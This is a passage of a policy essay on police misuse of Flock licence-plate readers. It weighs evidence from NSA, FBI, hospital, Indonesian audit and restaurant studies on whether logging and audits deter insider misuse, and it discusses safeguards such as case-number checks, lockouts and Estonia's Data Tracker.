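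Flock also cut its default storage period for plate scans from 30 days to seven, though existing customers keep their current period unless they change it. The shorter period limits how far back a prying officer can look, but it would have made little difference to Bakely, whose ex-boyfriend sometimes searched for her dozens of times a week.

### What lawmakers and courts did

Thirteen states require police departments to audit plate-reader searches, and at least eight have made misuse a crime, according to New York University's Policing Project. In other states, prosecutors may have no crime to charge. In Jerome County, Idaho, then-sheriff George Oppedyk searched for his wife's car several times a day, even after a prosecutor had complained about him to the state attorney general. He said he was checking the system's reliability. The attorney general declined to charge him and says plate-reader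 misuse is not in itself a crime under Idaho law. Gary Taylor, the current sheriff, asked the Post what would deter others from doing the same.

California law has a similar gap. *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech* (Lartey, 2026) describes a San Jose officer who looked up a woman who had accused his cousin of domestic violence, then told the cousin where she had been. The city fired him, but prosecutors did not charge him, at least partly because the state's law on unauthorised searches does not cover plate-reader data.

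On 30 September 2026, Missouri's governor, Mike Kehoe, ordered police to state a legitimate purpose for each search and to audit their searches monthly. He wants the legislature to turn the order into law, with serious penalties. A bill in Wyoming would require police to delete a plate scan within three minutes unless it was relevant to an investigation or a violation of the law. Republican members of Congress filed at least two bills in July to restrict plate readers, and Hawley led a Senate hearing on 23 September.

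Virginia forbids its police to share plate-reader data with federal agencies or other states. But in January 2026 the state's crime commission found 20 agencies sharing it with police in other states and nine giving federal agencies continuous access.

Reason's *Judge says warrantless Flock search violated driver's Fourth Amendment rights* (2026) covers an October ruling in which a federal judge called the Flock system "a type of indiscriminate mass surveillance". If other courts agree, officers will need a judge's approval before a search, which the Institute for Justice has long wanted. Christian Quinn, a former police commander in Virginia, told the Post that warrants could delay the response to active threats, since officers usually need plate data quickly. That objection is fair for a kidnapping, but much weaker when an officer repeatedly searches for the same woman's car.

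### Did the logs work?

Langley argues that they did. He told the Post that misuse is inevitable and that a company can only make sure officers know they "will be held accountable". He also thinks Steffman was going to track his ex-partner "one way or another", and that the million or more criminal investigations the cameras support each year justify the trade-off. David Ulevitch, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in Flock, said the system had exposed 40 officers who would otherwise have escaped discipline.

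Flock's logs have helped prosecutors. Without them, prosecutors in Milwaukee would have had a woman's suspicion that her boyfriend knew too much, but no list of 179 searches with times and reasons. Some abusers would have found other methods without Flock. Prosecutors in California said that a former deputy, Alexander Vanny, used Flock to stalk his former fiancée and also hid a camera in a bathroom.

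Ulevitch's claim is weaker, because many of those officers could not have committed the offence without the camera network. Ayala allegedly tracked two people's cars with a few keystrokes while on duty. Without the cameras, he would have had to follow them in person or plant a tracker, and fewer people would go to that trouble.

Critics point out that the logs existed throughout the misuse. Torin Monahan, who studies surveillance at the University of North Carolina, calls Flock's approach "a performance of accountability". The Braselton log contained about 600 improper searches before anyone arrested the man who made them, and the Lufkin log allegedly contained more than 10,000. Flock has partly conceded the point, saying in a statement in WKBW's *Flock rolls out new police auditing and accountability controls following surveillance concerns* that locking officers out would be better than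 "simply documenting misuse after the fact".

For most of the network's life, though, hardly anybody read its search log. Officers in Norfolk could reasonably assume that no supervisor would open it. Coty Wayne Hall, whom the police in Niceville, Florida, fired over 192 improper searches, told the Post that the department didn't audit the system as much as it should. The cases are good evidence that an unread log does not stop a determined or careless officer. They can't show how many officers considered an improper search and decided against it, because the log records only searches that were made.

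A lockout would cut the longest cases short. If the system suspended an officer after ten searches for the same plate without a valid case, Zahir could have made at most 20 searches for the two cars. The rule would also lock out some honest detectives, so an administrator would have to restore their access quickly. Flock keeps its actual criteria secret, saying that publishing them would help people avoid detection.

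Almost any software would miss misuse that takes only a few searches under a plausible label, because the searches would look ordinary. In Menasha, Wisconsin, officer Cristian Morales is accused of running five. An investigator's affidavit alleges that he used Flock to check whether his girlfriend had gone to a clinic to end a pregnancy. He labelled the searches "welfare" checks, and has pleaded not guilty.

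### Why the number of cases rose

In April 2026, Ingraham (2026), in *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*, counted at least 14 such cases in recent years. By 3 August, the article's updated title included the word "dozens". At least 84 of the 197 incidents in the Institute for Justice's database date from July to September 2026.

The rise in cases could come from better detection rather than worse behaviour by officers. Suppose 100 officers misuse a system each year and their departments catch 10 of them. If better auditing raises the share caught from 10 to 30 per cent, the number of cases triples. If the auditing also deters a third of the offenders, about 67 remain and departments catch 20 of them, which is still twice as many as before.

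The dates of the offences suggest that something like this has happened. In Polk County, Georgia, state agents arrested a former officer in August 2026 over searches from 2024 and 2025, which had been in the log all along but had only recently come under scrutiny. Publicity probably helped too. *Washington Post Investigation Finds Police Misuse of Flock License Plate Camera Network* (2026) reports the Post's statement that its reporting led to the discipline of two officers. In Itasca, Illinois, the police fired an officer after a news organisation asked for records.

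Of the latest 84 entries in the database, 46 are in Georgia, which has about 3 per cent of the American population. Georgia's officers are probably not that much worse than everyone else's. Their misuse is probably more likely to come to light, because it is a crime there, state investigators take up cases from local forces, and Atlanta's reporters cover Flock closely. Georgia may also have more cameras than most states, since Flock started there, which would give its officers more opportunity for misuse.

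Some of the rise could still be real. Flock has grown quickly, and more users with more cameras will produce more misuse even if each officer behaves as before. The Conyers searches allegedly ran from April to July 2026, while arrests for similar misuse were in the news.

Nobody knows how common misuse is. Ulevitch called the 40 or so known cases "an infinitesimally small number", and 60 offenders among 140,000 users would be about one in 2,300, but that counts only people who were caught. The ACLU points out that Flock and its tools might be catching 95 per cent of violators or 5 per cent. If 60 is 95 per cent of the total, there are about 63 offenders, or one user in 2,200, but if it is 5 per cent, there are 1,200, or about one user in 120. No independent evaluator had tested the tool when the ACLU wrote. Hall claimed that "pretty much everybody" in the Niceville department used the system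 improperly, while its chief said that an audit had found only one offender. Hall had an obvious reason to exaggerate, and the chief had an obvious reason to be satisfied with the audit.

Flock's records could narrow this range. The company could run Audit Assistance over the logs from 2024 and compare the share of users it flags with the share it flags now, agency by agency. The comparison would have to use the date of each search, because arrests can come years later. If the share had fallen most in agencies that turned the tool on early, that would be evidence of deterrence. But the share might also have fallen because officers learned to spread out their searches or enter a real but unrelated case number, so somebody would also have to read a random sample of unflagged searches.

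## Evidence on deterrence from other systems

Deterrence means people refrain from an act because they expect to be punished for it. The Flock log can't measure this, since it records only the searches officers made. Better evidence comes from organisations that changed how they monitored staff and then compared misuse before and after the change, or with a group whose monitoring stayed the same.

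Since the Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria in the 1760s, writers on punishment have argued that its power to deter depends on how likely, how quick and how severe it is. The economist Gary Becker turned part of this into arithmetic in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In its simplest form, a person who would gain b from an act and lose S if caught has reason to hold back when:

p × S > b

Deterrence depends on how likely a person thinks they are to get caught, and a punishment that may come years later feels less severe. In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the research and found much better support for raising the chance of getting caught than for lengthening prison sentences that are already long.

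For an insider who misuses a database, p is the product of four chances: that the log records the act, that somebody reads the entry, that the reader recognises it as improper, and that the organisation acts on it. Suppose the log is complete, a supervisor reads 1 per cent of it, she recognises one in five of the improper entries she reads, and her managers act on half of what she reports. Then p is 1 × 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.5, or one in 1,000. An officer who would lose $50,000 by being sacked faces an expected cost of $50 for each improper search.

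Improving a log that already records everything can't raise the chance that misuse is caught. Staff act on what they believe, so reviews deter only those who know about them.

### How the NSA found twelve abusers

Analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) can search the foreign communications it has collected and order collection from new phone numbers and email addresses. In a letter to Senator Charles Grassley, the agency's Office of the Inspector General (NSA OIG, 2013) listed 12 confirmed cases of deliberate misuse since the start of 2003. At least eight involved a current or former partner.

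| How the misuse came to light | Cases | Time until discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Review of audit logs | 4 | Four days in one case, within the year in the others |
| Report from the agency's compliance office, with no detail on how it knew | 1 | The year the misuse ended |
| Polygraph test, or an approaching one | 3 | Seven years, two years, not stated |
| The employee's own admission in other circumstances | 2 | Within the year |
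| A woman who suspected that the employee was listening to her calls | 1 | About five years |
| Not stated | 1 | Not stated |

Log reviews found misuse fastest, but they accounted for only four of the 12 cases, or perhaps six if the two unclear ones also began that way. All four were improper searches. Five other cases involved ordering new collection, which is more intrusive, and the letter doesn't attribute the discovery of any of them to a log review. In one, an employee ordered collection on the phone numbers of nine foreign women between about 1998 and 2003 and listened to their calls. He was caught because one of the women, with whom he was having an affair, told another government employee of her suspicions.

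The polygraph cases fit the theory. The US National Research Council concluded in 2003 that polygraphs were not accurate enough for screening employees, but people who believe a test works may still confess. In 2011, an employee due for a test admitted that he had searched for his girlfriend's number in 2004. The system had logged the search, but apparently nobody noticed the entry for seven years. He had also tried to search for his own home number, but the system automatically blocked that search at once because the number belonged to an American.

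The punishments were mild. Seven of the 12 employees resigned or retired before the agency disciplined them. Two other civilians received reprimands, one with a 10-day suspension. Two members of the military were demoted and lost half their pay for two months, and a third lost database access. The letter mentions six referrals to the Justice Department and no prosecutions.

Even a quick audit didn't deter everyone. One analyst searched for six of his ex-girlfriend's email addresses on his first day with access. Reviewers caught him in four days, and he said he had wanted to practise.

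### The FBI's searches for Americans

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008, lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. This includes their calls and messages with Americans. The FBI receives a small part of the collection, which its staff can search by an American's name, phone number or email address. Each search must be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence. Until 2024, staff could also search for evidence of a crime.

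The FBI changed its software, approval rules and discipline on known dates, and Justice Department lawyers checked its searches throughout. *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), by the Justice Department's inspector general, gives the counts for the first five years. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, gives the latest count. Each year runs from December to November, and a search term counts once however often staff use it.

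| Year ending November | Search terms for Americans | Main changes during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | None; staff already had to choose a reason from a menu |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Section 702 data excluded unless the user asks for it; lawyers approve large batches; typed reasons replace the menu |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Senior approval for searches on politicians and journalists; compulsory annual training |
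| 2023 | 57,094 | Graduated penalties for careless searches; lawyers approve all batches |
| 2024 | 5,518 | New law: prior approval for every search on an American, and an audit of them all |
| 2025 | 7,413 | No comparable change |

A single investigation into foreign hackers accounted for most of the jump in 2021, so 2020 is the fairer starting point.

Requiring staff to record their reasons did little by itself to prevent improper searches at the FBI. The bureau began to require a reason for each search on an American in 2019, after the court that supervises its foreign intelligence surveillance complained that its records were inadequate. In 2020 and 2021, staff still ran improper searches on people arrested during the 2020 protests, on members of Congress and on more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The court doubted that picking a reason from a menu counted as stating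 the facts behind a search.

Changing the default had a large and fairly clear effect. Until the summer of 2021, the FBI's software included Section 702 data in a search unless the user opted out, so some staff searched it without knowing. After the change, searches for Americans fell so sharply within months that the court saw no other apparent explanation. This isn't deterrence, because these staff had never meant to search the data.

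The bureau's own auditors sampled searches before and after that change and found that 82 per cent followed the rules in the year to March 2021, and 96 per cent in the nine months from July 2021. The samples included other surveillance data, and Justice Department lawyers thought the auditors had got better at applying the rules between the two samples.

There is also strong evidence for requiring approval, at least for batch jobs, in which one command runs many searches with a single justification. Government lawyers found tens of thousands of improper searches from batch jobs between 2019 and 2021. They have found only two that failed the legal standard since September 2023, when an FBI lawyer's approval became mandatory for every batch job. The number of batch jobs also fell, from 51 in the spring of 2022 to five in the spring of 2025.

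The FBI's deputy director must approve searches on elected officials, candidates and journalists. Former deputy director Paul Abbate told the inspector general that he had turned down several requests. The FBI keeps no record of refused requests, so nobody can count how many bad searches this requirement has prevented.

The effect of typed reasons is harder to isolate. Among the searches that government lawyers reviewed, the share that failed the legal standard dropped from about 9.4 per cent in 2021 to 3.1 per cent in 2022, and to under 1 per cent in the year after the 2024 law. DOJ OIG thought that typing a reason probably helped, because it made staff think about the rule first and gave auditors something to check. But the training and the approvals were introduced in the same period, and the inspector general did not estimate the effect of any single reform. Some staff also avoided giving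 a reason. One employee labelled a search on an American as a search on a foreigner to see the results without typing anything.

The 2024 law came closest to making detection certain. Government lawyers reviewed all of the roughly 9,089 searches, counting repeats, that the FBI labelled as concerning Americans in the following year. They reviewed about 175 a week, while nobody in Norfolk was reading the roughly 2,200 plate searches made there each week. The lawyers found 127 searches that broke a rule. Sixty-eight failed the legal standard, including 37 because of typing errors.

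Penalties were rare and light. The FBI judged more than 800 cases between June 2023 and November 2024 and found negligence in six. Those employees lost access until they had retrained. It referred one other employee for possible deliberate or reckless misconduct. Yet several witnesses had heard colleagues talk of "FISA jail". If that talk was typical, employees strongly feared a near-certain review even though the penalty was mild.

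It may also have deterred staff from running searches they ought to run, and several officials worried that they might miss a threat as a result. The evidence for this is mostly hearsay, since none of the interviewed employees who run searches said they were reluctant themselves. Nobody has analysed how much of the 90 per cent fall in 2024 came from fear, how much from paperwork, and how much from staff no longer running pointless searches.

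The count then rose by 34 per cent in 2025, which ODNI calls a slight increase. Searches made to meet disclosure duties in court cases rose from 113 to 1,081, which would account for about half of the increase if the total includes them. A government fact sheet, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, instead compares 2025 with 2022 and reports a 94 per cent drop.

Even the full audit had gaps, because it covered only searches that staff had labelled as concerning Americans. When lawyers separately checked 10,667 searches labelled as concerning foreigners, they found 64 that concerned Americans. In August 2024, government lawyers also learned of a filter in the FBI's main search system that let staff pick out messages involving a particular person. Each use amounted to a new search, but the system had not recorded these uses, so the lawyers couldn't check them. The FBI switched the filter off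 in early 2025 and brought it back once the system logged its use.

The FBI's record is therefore better evidence about carelessness and misunderstanding than about spite. The inspector general relied on the government lawyers' judgements about individual searches and had only a year of data under the new law, which was too little to conclude that the problem was over.

Congress let Section 702 lapse in June 2026, on the 12th if it kept to the date in *FISA spy tool to lapse June 12 unless deal can get done* (Bullis, 2026). A month later, Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) found lawmakers in no hurry to restore it. Existing court orders let collection continue until 17 March 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). Senior Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew the law before the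 new Congress sits, while Senator Ron Wyden and privacy groups are holding out for major reforms, especially a warrant requirement.

The FBI's search rules are part of the procedures that the court approves, so they presumably still apply while the court's orders last. The full audit was less certain to continue, because the 2024 law set that duty to end by 20 April 2026 at the latest. The FBI's internal audit office was also short of staff, and the bureau had removed the office's assistant director post.

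### Minnesota's driver records

In 2011, Anne Rasmusson, a former police officer in Minnesota, asked the state who had viewed her driving licence record, which included her photograph and home address. The log showed that 104 officers from 18 agencies had looked her up 425 times over several years.

The federal Driver's Privacy Protection Act, in force since the 1990s, lets a victim claim at least $2,500 for a violation. For 425 lookups that comes to $1,062,500, and Rasmusson's settlements totalled a little over $1 million, most of it paid by Minneapolis and St Paul. Although the log was complete and the sums were large, an officer had little reason to expect that anyone would read the log or that he would have to pay the money himself.

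In February 2013, Minnesota's Office of the Legislative Auditor estimated in *Law Enforcement's Use of State Databases* that more than half of the law enforcement officers who used the driver records had made questionable searches in the 2012 financial year. The auditors looked for suspicious patterns, such as searching mostly for people of one sex or for people who shared the officer's surname. These patterns are weak evidence of misuse, particularly in Minnesota, where an officer called Johnson will look up many people with the same surname during ordinary work. The true share of officers who misused the records could be far below half.

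Some cases could be detected without statistical analysis. A month earlier, the state's natural resources department had disclosed that a manager in its enforcement division had looked up about 5,000 people, most of them women, in some 19,000 searches over nearly five years. He would probably have been near the top of any list of users ranked by number of searches.

The audit covered a single year, so it can't show whether the publicity and the payouts changed how officers behaved afterwards.

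### A warning email in a hospital

A hospital study comes much closer to a proper test. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access to Protected Health Information* (JAMA Network Open, 2022) followed 444 employees of a large academic medical centre whom monitoring software had flagged for opening a patient's record without authorisation. The hospital sent 219 of them a warning email on the night of the access and sent the other 225 nothing.

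Of the 219 people who got the warning email, 4 did it again (2 per cent), compared with 90 of the 225 who heard nothing (40 per cent). The repeat rate was about 95 per cent lower among those warned.

The software recorded and flagged both groups in the same way, but two in five of the people who were not told carried on. The others received an email the same day to let them know that somebody had noticed, and this seems to have been enough to deter them without any suspension or dismissal.

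The researchers classed the study as a nonrandomised trial, so the two groups may have differed in ways that affected the result. It covered one hospital for a short period and measured only repeat offences, so it can't show whether the emails discouraged people who had never snooped. The software could also miss a warned employee who asked a colleague to open the record. Still, the gap between 2 and 40 per cent is large enough that modest differences between the groups are unlikely to explain all of it.

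An email may also deter a curious nurse more than a determined stalker. Many people who open a colleague's or a neighbour's file probably don't consider it a serious offence, and they learn otherwise from the privacy office's message. But Roman, the Florida deputy who put an actress's number plate on a hot list, told investigators that he already knew it was wrong.

### Indonesian roads

*Monitoring Corruption* (2007), by the economist Benjamin Olken, describes the cleanest experiment on the chance of getting caught. More than 600 villages on Java, Indonesia, were each about to build a road with government money. Normally a village had about a 4 per cent chance of an audit by the central government's auditors. Before construction started, Olken had a randomly chosen group of villages told that their project would certainly be audited. The auditors would present their findings at a public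 village meeting.

He measured theft independently of the auditors. Engineers dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate how much rock, sand and gravel the builders had used. Surveyors collected local prices, and interviewers asked villagers what workers had earned. He counted the difference between the resulting cost estimate and the village's official accounts as missing money.

About 28 per cent of the spending was missing in villages with the usual chance of an audit. Making an audit certain cut that by about 8 percentage points, so nearly a fifth was still missing in villages that knew the auditors were coming. An audit doesn't always lead to punishment, and auditors often check whether the paperwork is in order, which a practised thief can arrange. Some village officials also seem to have switched methods, because they hired more of their relatives when they expected an audit.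 A second measure, inviting more villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, had little effect on average.

Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause and effect than anything from the police or intelligence agencies. But the experiment compared only audit rates of 4 and 100 per cent, so it doesn't show what a police force would gain by checking 10 per cent of searches instead of 1 per cent. It also covered one project per village, and officials who face the same auditors every year may learn how to satisfy or bribe them.

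### Theft in restaurants

Restaurant tills have recorded every order for decades, but some waiters have still stolen. A common trick is to take cash from one table, move an item from its bill to another table's, and keep the difference. *Cleaning House* (2015), by Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee, covers 392 restaurants from five companies that bought software to spot such patterns and alert managers. It compares restaurants that had installed the software with others that hadn't yet.

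Theft that the software could identify fell by about 22 per cent, or only some $24 a week per restaurant, while revenue rose by about 7 per cent, or nearly $3,000 a week. The researchers concluded that existing staff had mostly changed their behaviour, and that managers had not simply replaced thieves with honest workers.

The tills in the study already logged the transactions, and the software gave managers a reason to look at them. This makes the study a fair parallel to Flock's review tool, which also reads an existing log.

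The companies chose when to install the software, however, so other changes they made at the same time could have produced part of the effect. The 22 per cent figure also covers only theft that the software could recognise. Waiters might have switched to methods it couldn't recognise, or they might have given up several methods at once, which would help to explain why revenue rose by so much more than measured theft fell.

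### Where misuse fell

In the hospital and the restaurants, misuse fell when somebody acted on existing records quickly enough for staff to connect the response with what they had done. People in the Indonesian villages heard about the audits before they could steal anything. After April 2024, FBI staff knew that a lawyer outside the bureau would read every search they labelled as concerning an American. In each case, people had a specific reason to believe that someone would look, but nobody gave such a reason to the officers who looked up Rasmusson.

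The severity of the penalty mattered less than one might expect. The hospital sent an email and the FBI mostly ordered retraining, while a law that could cost $2,500 a lookup doesn't seem to have deterred Minnesota's officers.

The reviewers were often independent of the people under review, as in the Indonesian villages and at the FBI. The restaurant managers were not independent, but they stood to gain from stopping the theft, unlike a police chief who misuses the system himself. None of these studies varied who did the reviewing, so it is unclear how much independence adds to deterrence.

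None of these studies separates the effect of tamper-evident logs from that of ordinary logging. The hospital, restaurant and Indonesian audit studies changed who looked at the records or how staff heard about it, and none compared a log that insiders could secretly alter with one they could not. The NSA's 12 cases are not useful evidence on this either, because people who erased their tracks well would not be among them. In August 2013, officials told the Associated Press that Edward Snowden, who had worked on the agency's systems as a contractor, had deleted or bypassed electronic logs, which made it hard to establish what he had taken.

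The theory predicts that tamper evidence adds almost nothing to deterrence for most insiders. A constable or a nurse can't edit the log, so the chance that it records the act is already close to 1. Tamper evidence should matter for administrators, and for chiefs who can give them orders, because they might otherwise expect to remove an entry before anyone read it.

An experiment on police chiefs would be possible but would have to be large. A plate-reader company could pick police departments at random and tell their chiefs that an outside body holds a fingerprint of the log. It would review searches in the same way in every department. Suppose one chief in 200 misuses the system each year, and the message halves that. The experiment would need about 9,400 departments in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference in a year, and Flock has only about 7,000 police customers.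 Following the chiefs for five years would cut the number to about 1,850 in each group. The researchers would also need their own copy of every department's log, or they would miss misuse by chiefs in the comparison group who deleted their searches.

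## Preventing misuse and letting outsiders check

Logs and reviews deal with misuse after it happens. Software can also block a request, as the NSA's did when an employee tried to search for his own home number.

Blocking a search works even on people whom logging won't deter, such as an officer too angry to think about consequences or a chief who expects nobody to read the log. It also prevents harm that a later review can't undo, since a stalker who looks up a number plate has what he wants within seconds. But the software has to decide with what it knows at that moment, while a reviewer can wait for the case file, so the software will sometimes block an honest officer in a hurry.

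### Approval, case numbers and warrants

A two-person rule takes more staff time for searches than for edits to a watchlist or a prompt, because searches are far more common. If each approval took two minutes, Norfolk's 315 searches a day would take ten and a half hours of staff time. A force could reduce that by requiring approval only for searches without a case number, or for repeated searches for the same plate.

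A rule that a second officer must approve each search fails if that officer is a friend who approves without reading, or a subordinate who doesn't dare refuse. The colleague who warned Jarmarus Brown in Orange City had no power to block his searches. According to 404 Media, Brown searched for his ex-girlfriend's plate at least 69 times, her mother's 24 times and her father's 15 times. A formal approver would have had his own name on each search, and so more reason to refuse. Sending requests at random to officers in other units or towns would also make it harder to trade favours.

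Rankin and Lauer report that the case numbers Flock is making compulsory come from each department's records system. How much misuse they prevent depends on how the software checks them. If it accepts any entry, officers will type "123". If it checks only that the case exists, a dishonest officer can enter the number of an unrelated case, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned. If it also checks that the plate appears in the case file, an officer looking up his ex-girlfriend has to add her plate to a real investigation's file, where the detective in charge, and possibly a defence lawyer, may read it.

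The last of these checks is the one worth adding, even though it requires connecting the plate reader to each department's records system, and an officer who gets a plate from a witness has to write it up before searching for it. Flock lets officers override the check in emergencies and automatically flags each override for review. An officer who falsely claims an emergency therefore still gets the results immediately, and the flag helps only if somebody reads it.

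When a search needs a warrant, someone outside the police decides whether to allow it. Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice called Flock's changes "window dressing" because "police officers are the ones deciding who and when to search". Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, also wants judges to control access, though he thought the changes "better than the opposite".

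If each warrant application took an hour, applying for Norfolk's current volume of searches would occupy about 40 officers full time, so the force would have to run far fewer of them. Frommer might welcome that, but a detective investigating a hit-and-run with one plate number from a witness would not, unless the rule let him search first and justify it later.

An officer who lies under oath to get a warrant commits a crime, and he would have to lie again each time the warrant expired. He could still succeed, because the judge usually hears only his side. The software also has to block any search without a warrant. Otherwise an officer can break the rule as easily as before.

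### Lockouts, deletion and expiry

The automatic lockout that Flock is developing would suspend some honest detectives along with the abusers. At the 1 per cent error rate assumed earlier, it would wrongly lock out about 1,400 of Flock's users, some in the middle of urgent cases. Restricting searches for the plate would be less disruptive than suspending the officer. A detective who had searched for a car ten times would then need a supervisor's approval to search for it again, but could otherwise keep using the system.

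A careful insider can stay under the limit or get someone else to search. Savannah dismissed six employees, and the accusations against them included letting an officer from another agency use the city's cameras, according to Rankin and Lauer.

Deleting plate scans sooner forces an officer who is tracking someone to search more often. If scans are kept for 30 days, an officer who wanted a year of an ex-partner's movements would need about 13 searches. If they are kept for seven days, the officer would need about 53. If a reviewer samples 1 per cent of all searches, the chance of picking at least one of that officer's rises from 12 to 41 per cent, although the reviewer still has to recognise it as improper.

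Short retention periods make it harder to investigate crimes that people report late. If a family comes home from a two-week holiday to a burgled house, the scans will be gone. The Washington Post reported that Flock's planned Evidence Mode would let officers keep scans for longer in cases that need it, and that agencies can extend the general retention period to as much as a year if an elected official or governing body approves. A dishonest officer could still keep scans by using Evidence Mode with the number of an unrelated case, or by photographing the screen.

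If list entries expire, a plate that an officer adds by hand, such as one from a car seen near a kidnapping, may drop off the list before any camera reads it. A stalker with access to the list can also get around the expiry by entering the plate again every morning.

### What honest officers lose

Police worry that strict rules will deter officers from searches they should run. Some FBI officials had the same worry after the 2024 law. Chuck Wexler, who directs the Police Executive Research Forum, a Washington think tank, told Rankin and Lauer that a community has a legitimate interest both in how police use information and in having a police department that can prevent crime. He expected department policy to balance the two better than changes by a company would.

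Any workable rule needs an override for emergencies, when delay does the most harm. Police used Flock's cameras to search for a suspect after a fatal shooting at Brown University, and to track down a former North Carolina officer who, according to the authorities, had threatened a mass shooting at a Louisiana festival. A grand jury later declined to charge him, but the officers looking for him couldn't have known that, and they could hardly have waited for someone to open a case file.

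Most searches are nothing like that, and many find nothing. Have I Been Flocked?'s *Flock and Cyble Inc. Pile on the Allegations* mentions 3,466 searches that failed to find a missing teenager, whom a woman at a Nebraska truck stop found instead. Neither one failure nor one success is enough to judge the cameras' usual value. Nobody seems to have measured how many useful searches officers would give up because of a new rule. A force could do so by recording every search that an officer abandons when the software asks for a case number, then having a detective check a sample to see whether they would have been useful.

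Lax rules also hurt investigations when they lead places to give up the cameras. By mid-August 2026, more than 50 agencies or jurisdictions had cancelled, suspended or rejected a Flock contract that year or switched off their cameras, according to a tracker run by DeFlock, a group that opposes plate readers. Many of these places were worried about immigration enforcement as well as stalking. Lufkin's police now have no Flock cameras, so they have lost more searches than a case-number check would have blocked.

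Langley says he previewed the new requirements with 100 police chiefs and all of them were supportive. He had an obvious reason to report agreement, but if his account is even roughly true, the chiefs objected less than their supplier had feared. Max Isaacs of New York University's Policing Project told the Post that the law should require such safeguards, and that relying on one company for them was "completely backward."

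### The dispute over public search logs

When officers search other towns' cameras, those towns' logs record the search. A few police departments released their logs under public records laws without removing the number plates. 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error* describes how this exposed searches by thousands of other departments, including searches that were part of active investigations. Cris van Pelt collected the files and built Have I Been Flocked? from them.

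Flock complained to the site's hosting companies, claiming that the site infringed its intellectual property and "poses an immediate threat to public safety". Cyble, a security firm, also complained to the host, but the site stayed online. By early January 2026, Flock had told customers that logs of searches by outside agencies would no longer include the officer's name, the plate or the typed reason. The change was "to protect active investigations and ensure officer safety", according to an email quoted in Have I Been Flocked?'s *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup*. Random identifiers had also helped volunteers to name officers, and Flock replaced these with the word "redacted".

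Flock has reason to be concerned. A search can mean that the driver is a suspect, a witness or a victim, and anyone who knows a plate can type it into the site. A drug dealer could check whether police had searched for his plate, though probably months afterwards. The Electronic Frontier Foundation also had the unredacted logs and chose not to publish them. One of its lawyers, Cara Gagliano, told 404 Media that "our policy is not to release data of surveillance victims". 404 Media held some of the same files for months and didn't publish them either.

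Van Pelt replies that the deleted fields are the ones a victim needs. Have I Been Flocked?'s *Two Tales of Real-World Flock Abuse* argues that a woman who enters her plate and finds her ex's name 411 times with the reason "inv" is probably the victim of a crime. The Milwaukee inquiry began when a driver found such a record. The deletions also hurt police departments, because campaigners could not have found the Braselton chief's searches in Capitola's log without the plates.

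Replacing each plate with a random code that stayed the same throughout the log would meet much of Flock's objection. An outsider could then see that one officer had searched for one car 400 times, each time giving the reason "sus", and ask the department about it without learning whose car it was. The driver still couldn't find her own car in the log, and would need a service that answers questions about a car only for the person who keeps it.

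### Estonia's Data Tracker

Estonia has run a similar system for government databases for years. Residents can log in to the state portal, eesti.ee, where the Data Tracker lists who has looked at their data, when and for what purpose. Each database owner has to build its own connection to the tracker, following a common specification, according to the Information System Authority's *Data tracker*. The owner then gets fewer letters from residents asking who has seen their records, and its auditors gain a tool for their own checks.

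Joining has been voluntary, and only a small share of databases have done so, according to the explanatory notes to a government bill (Sepp, Aas and colleagues, 2026, *Avaliku teabe seaduse ja teiste seaduste muutmise seaduse eelnõu seletuskiri*). The bill, *Avaliku teabe seaduse muutmise ja sellega seonduvalt teiste seaduste muutmise seadus* (2026), would require databases on the state's data exchange network to join from 1 January 2028. It would exempt databases that don't contain Estonian personal identification codes and those that exist to carry out an international treaty. Owners who rely on an exemption would have to tell the Information System Authority why.

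Residents could see entries for three years, or less if the database keeps its logs for a shorter time. When a search is confidential, as in a police investigation, the entry would appear once the restriction ended. The bill doesn't limit how long a restriction can last, so a resident might never see an entry that is restricted for more than three years.

The organisation that made the search would send the entry to the tracker, which is a weak point if its head is the person misusing the data. The database that supplied the data may also send its own record of the search, but it doesn't have to, and it may not do so if the searcher has restricted the resident's right to know. Making that second record compulsory would give residents a record that the searcher couldn't suppress.

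Maarja Kirss of Estonia's Data Protection Inspectorate calls the tracker a preventive mechanism, because officials know that residents can check on them. In Plantera's *With the data tracker, visibility prevents misuse*, she gives the example of a doctor who opens the medical records of a neighbour who isn't a patient. Penalties are typically no more than €100, and she thinks knowing that you are being logged matters more than the amount. The hospital email experiment supports her on that point, but she gives no figures for misuse before and after the tracker.

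In 2020 the inspectorate fined a police officer €48 for using a police database for private research, the third-smallest of the 3,050 fines listed by GDPR Enforcement Tracker. The tracker's entry doesn't include how the inspectorate discovered the misuse.

In a larger case in 2023, a think tank called the Family Foundation obtained population register data on thousands of childless women on behalf of the University of Tartu, and wrote to ask them why they had no children. The survey itself showed the women that somebody had their details, so they didn't need the Data Tracker to find out. The inspectorate fined the foundation €30,000, but a court annulled the fine in May 2025, according to ERR News' *Estonian court throws out data watchdog's €30,000 fine on Family Foundation*. ERR News also reported that the inspectorate took the case to the Supreme Court and began to supervise how the Interior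 Ministry releases register data.

The tracker doesn't cover private companies unless they help to provide a public service, so a shopper could not use it to find out who had put her on a store's watchlist. Copying it for plate readers would create another problem, because the registered keeper of a car is not always its driver. If a woman fled in a car registered to her violent husband, he would see that the police were looking for it. The restriction on confidential searches would have to cover such cases, and someone other than the officer who ran the search should decide when it applies.

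### Proofs about a secret list

Estonia's method suits searches because each one concerns a single person. A watchlist raises a different problem, since the police can't show it to the public and the public has no other way of knowing who is on it.

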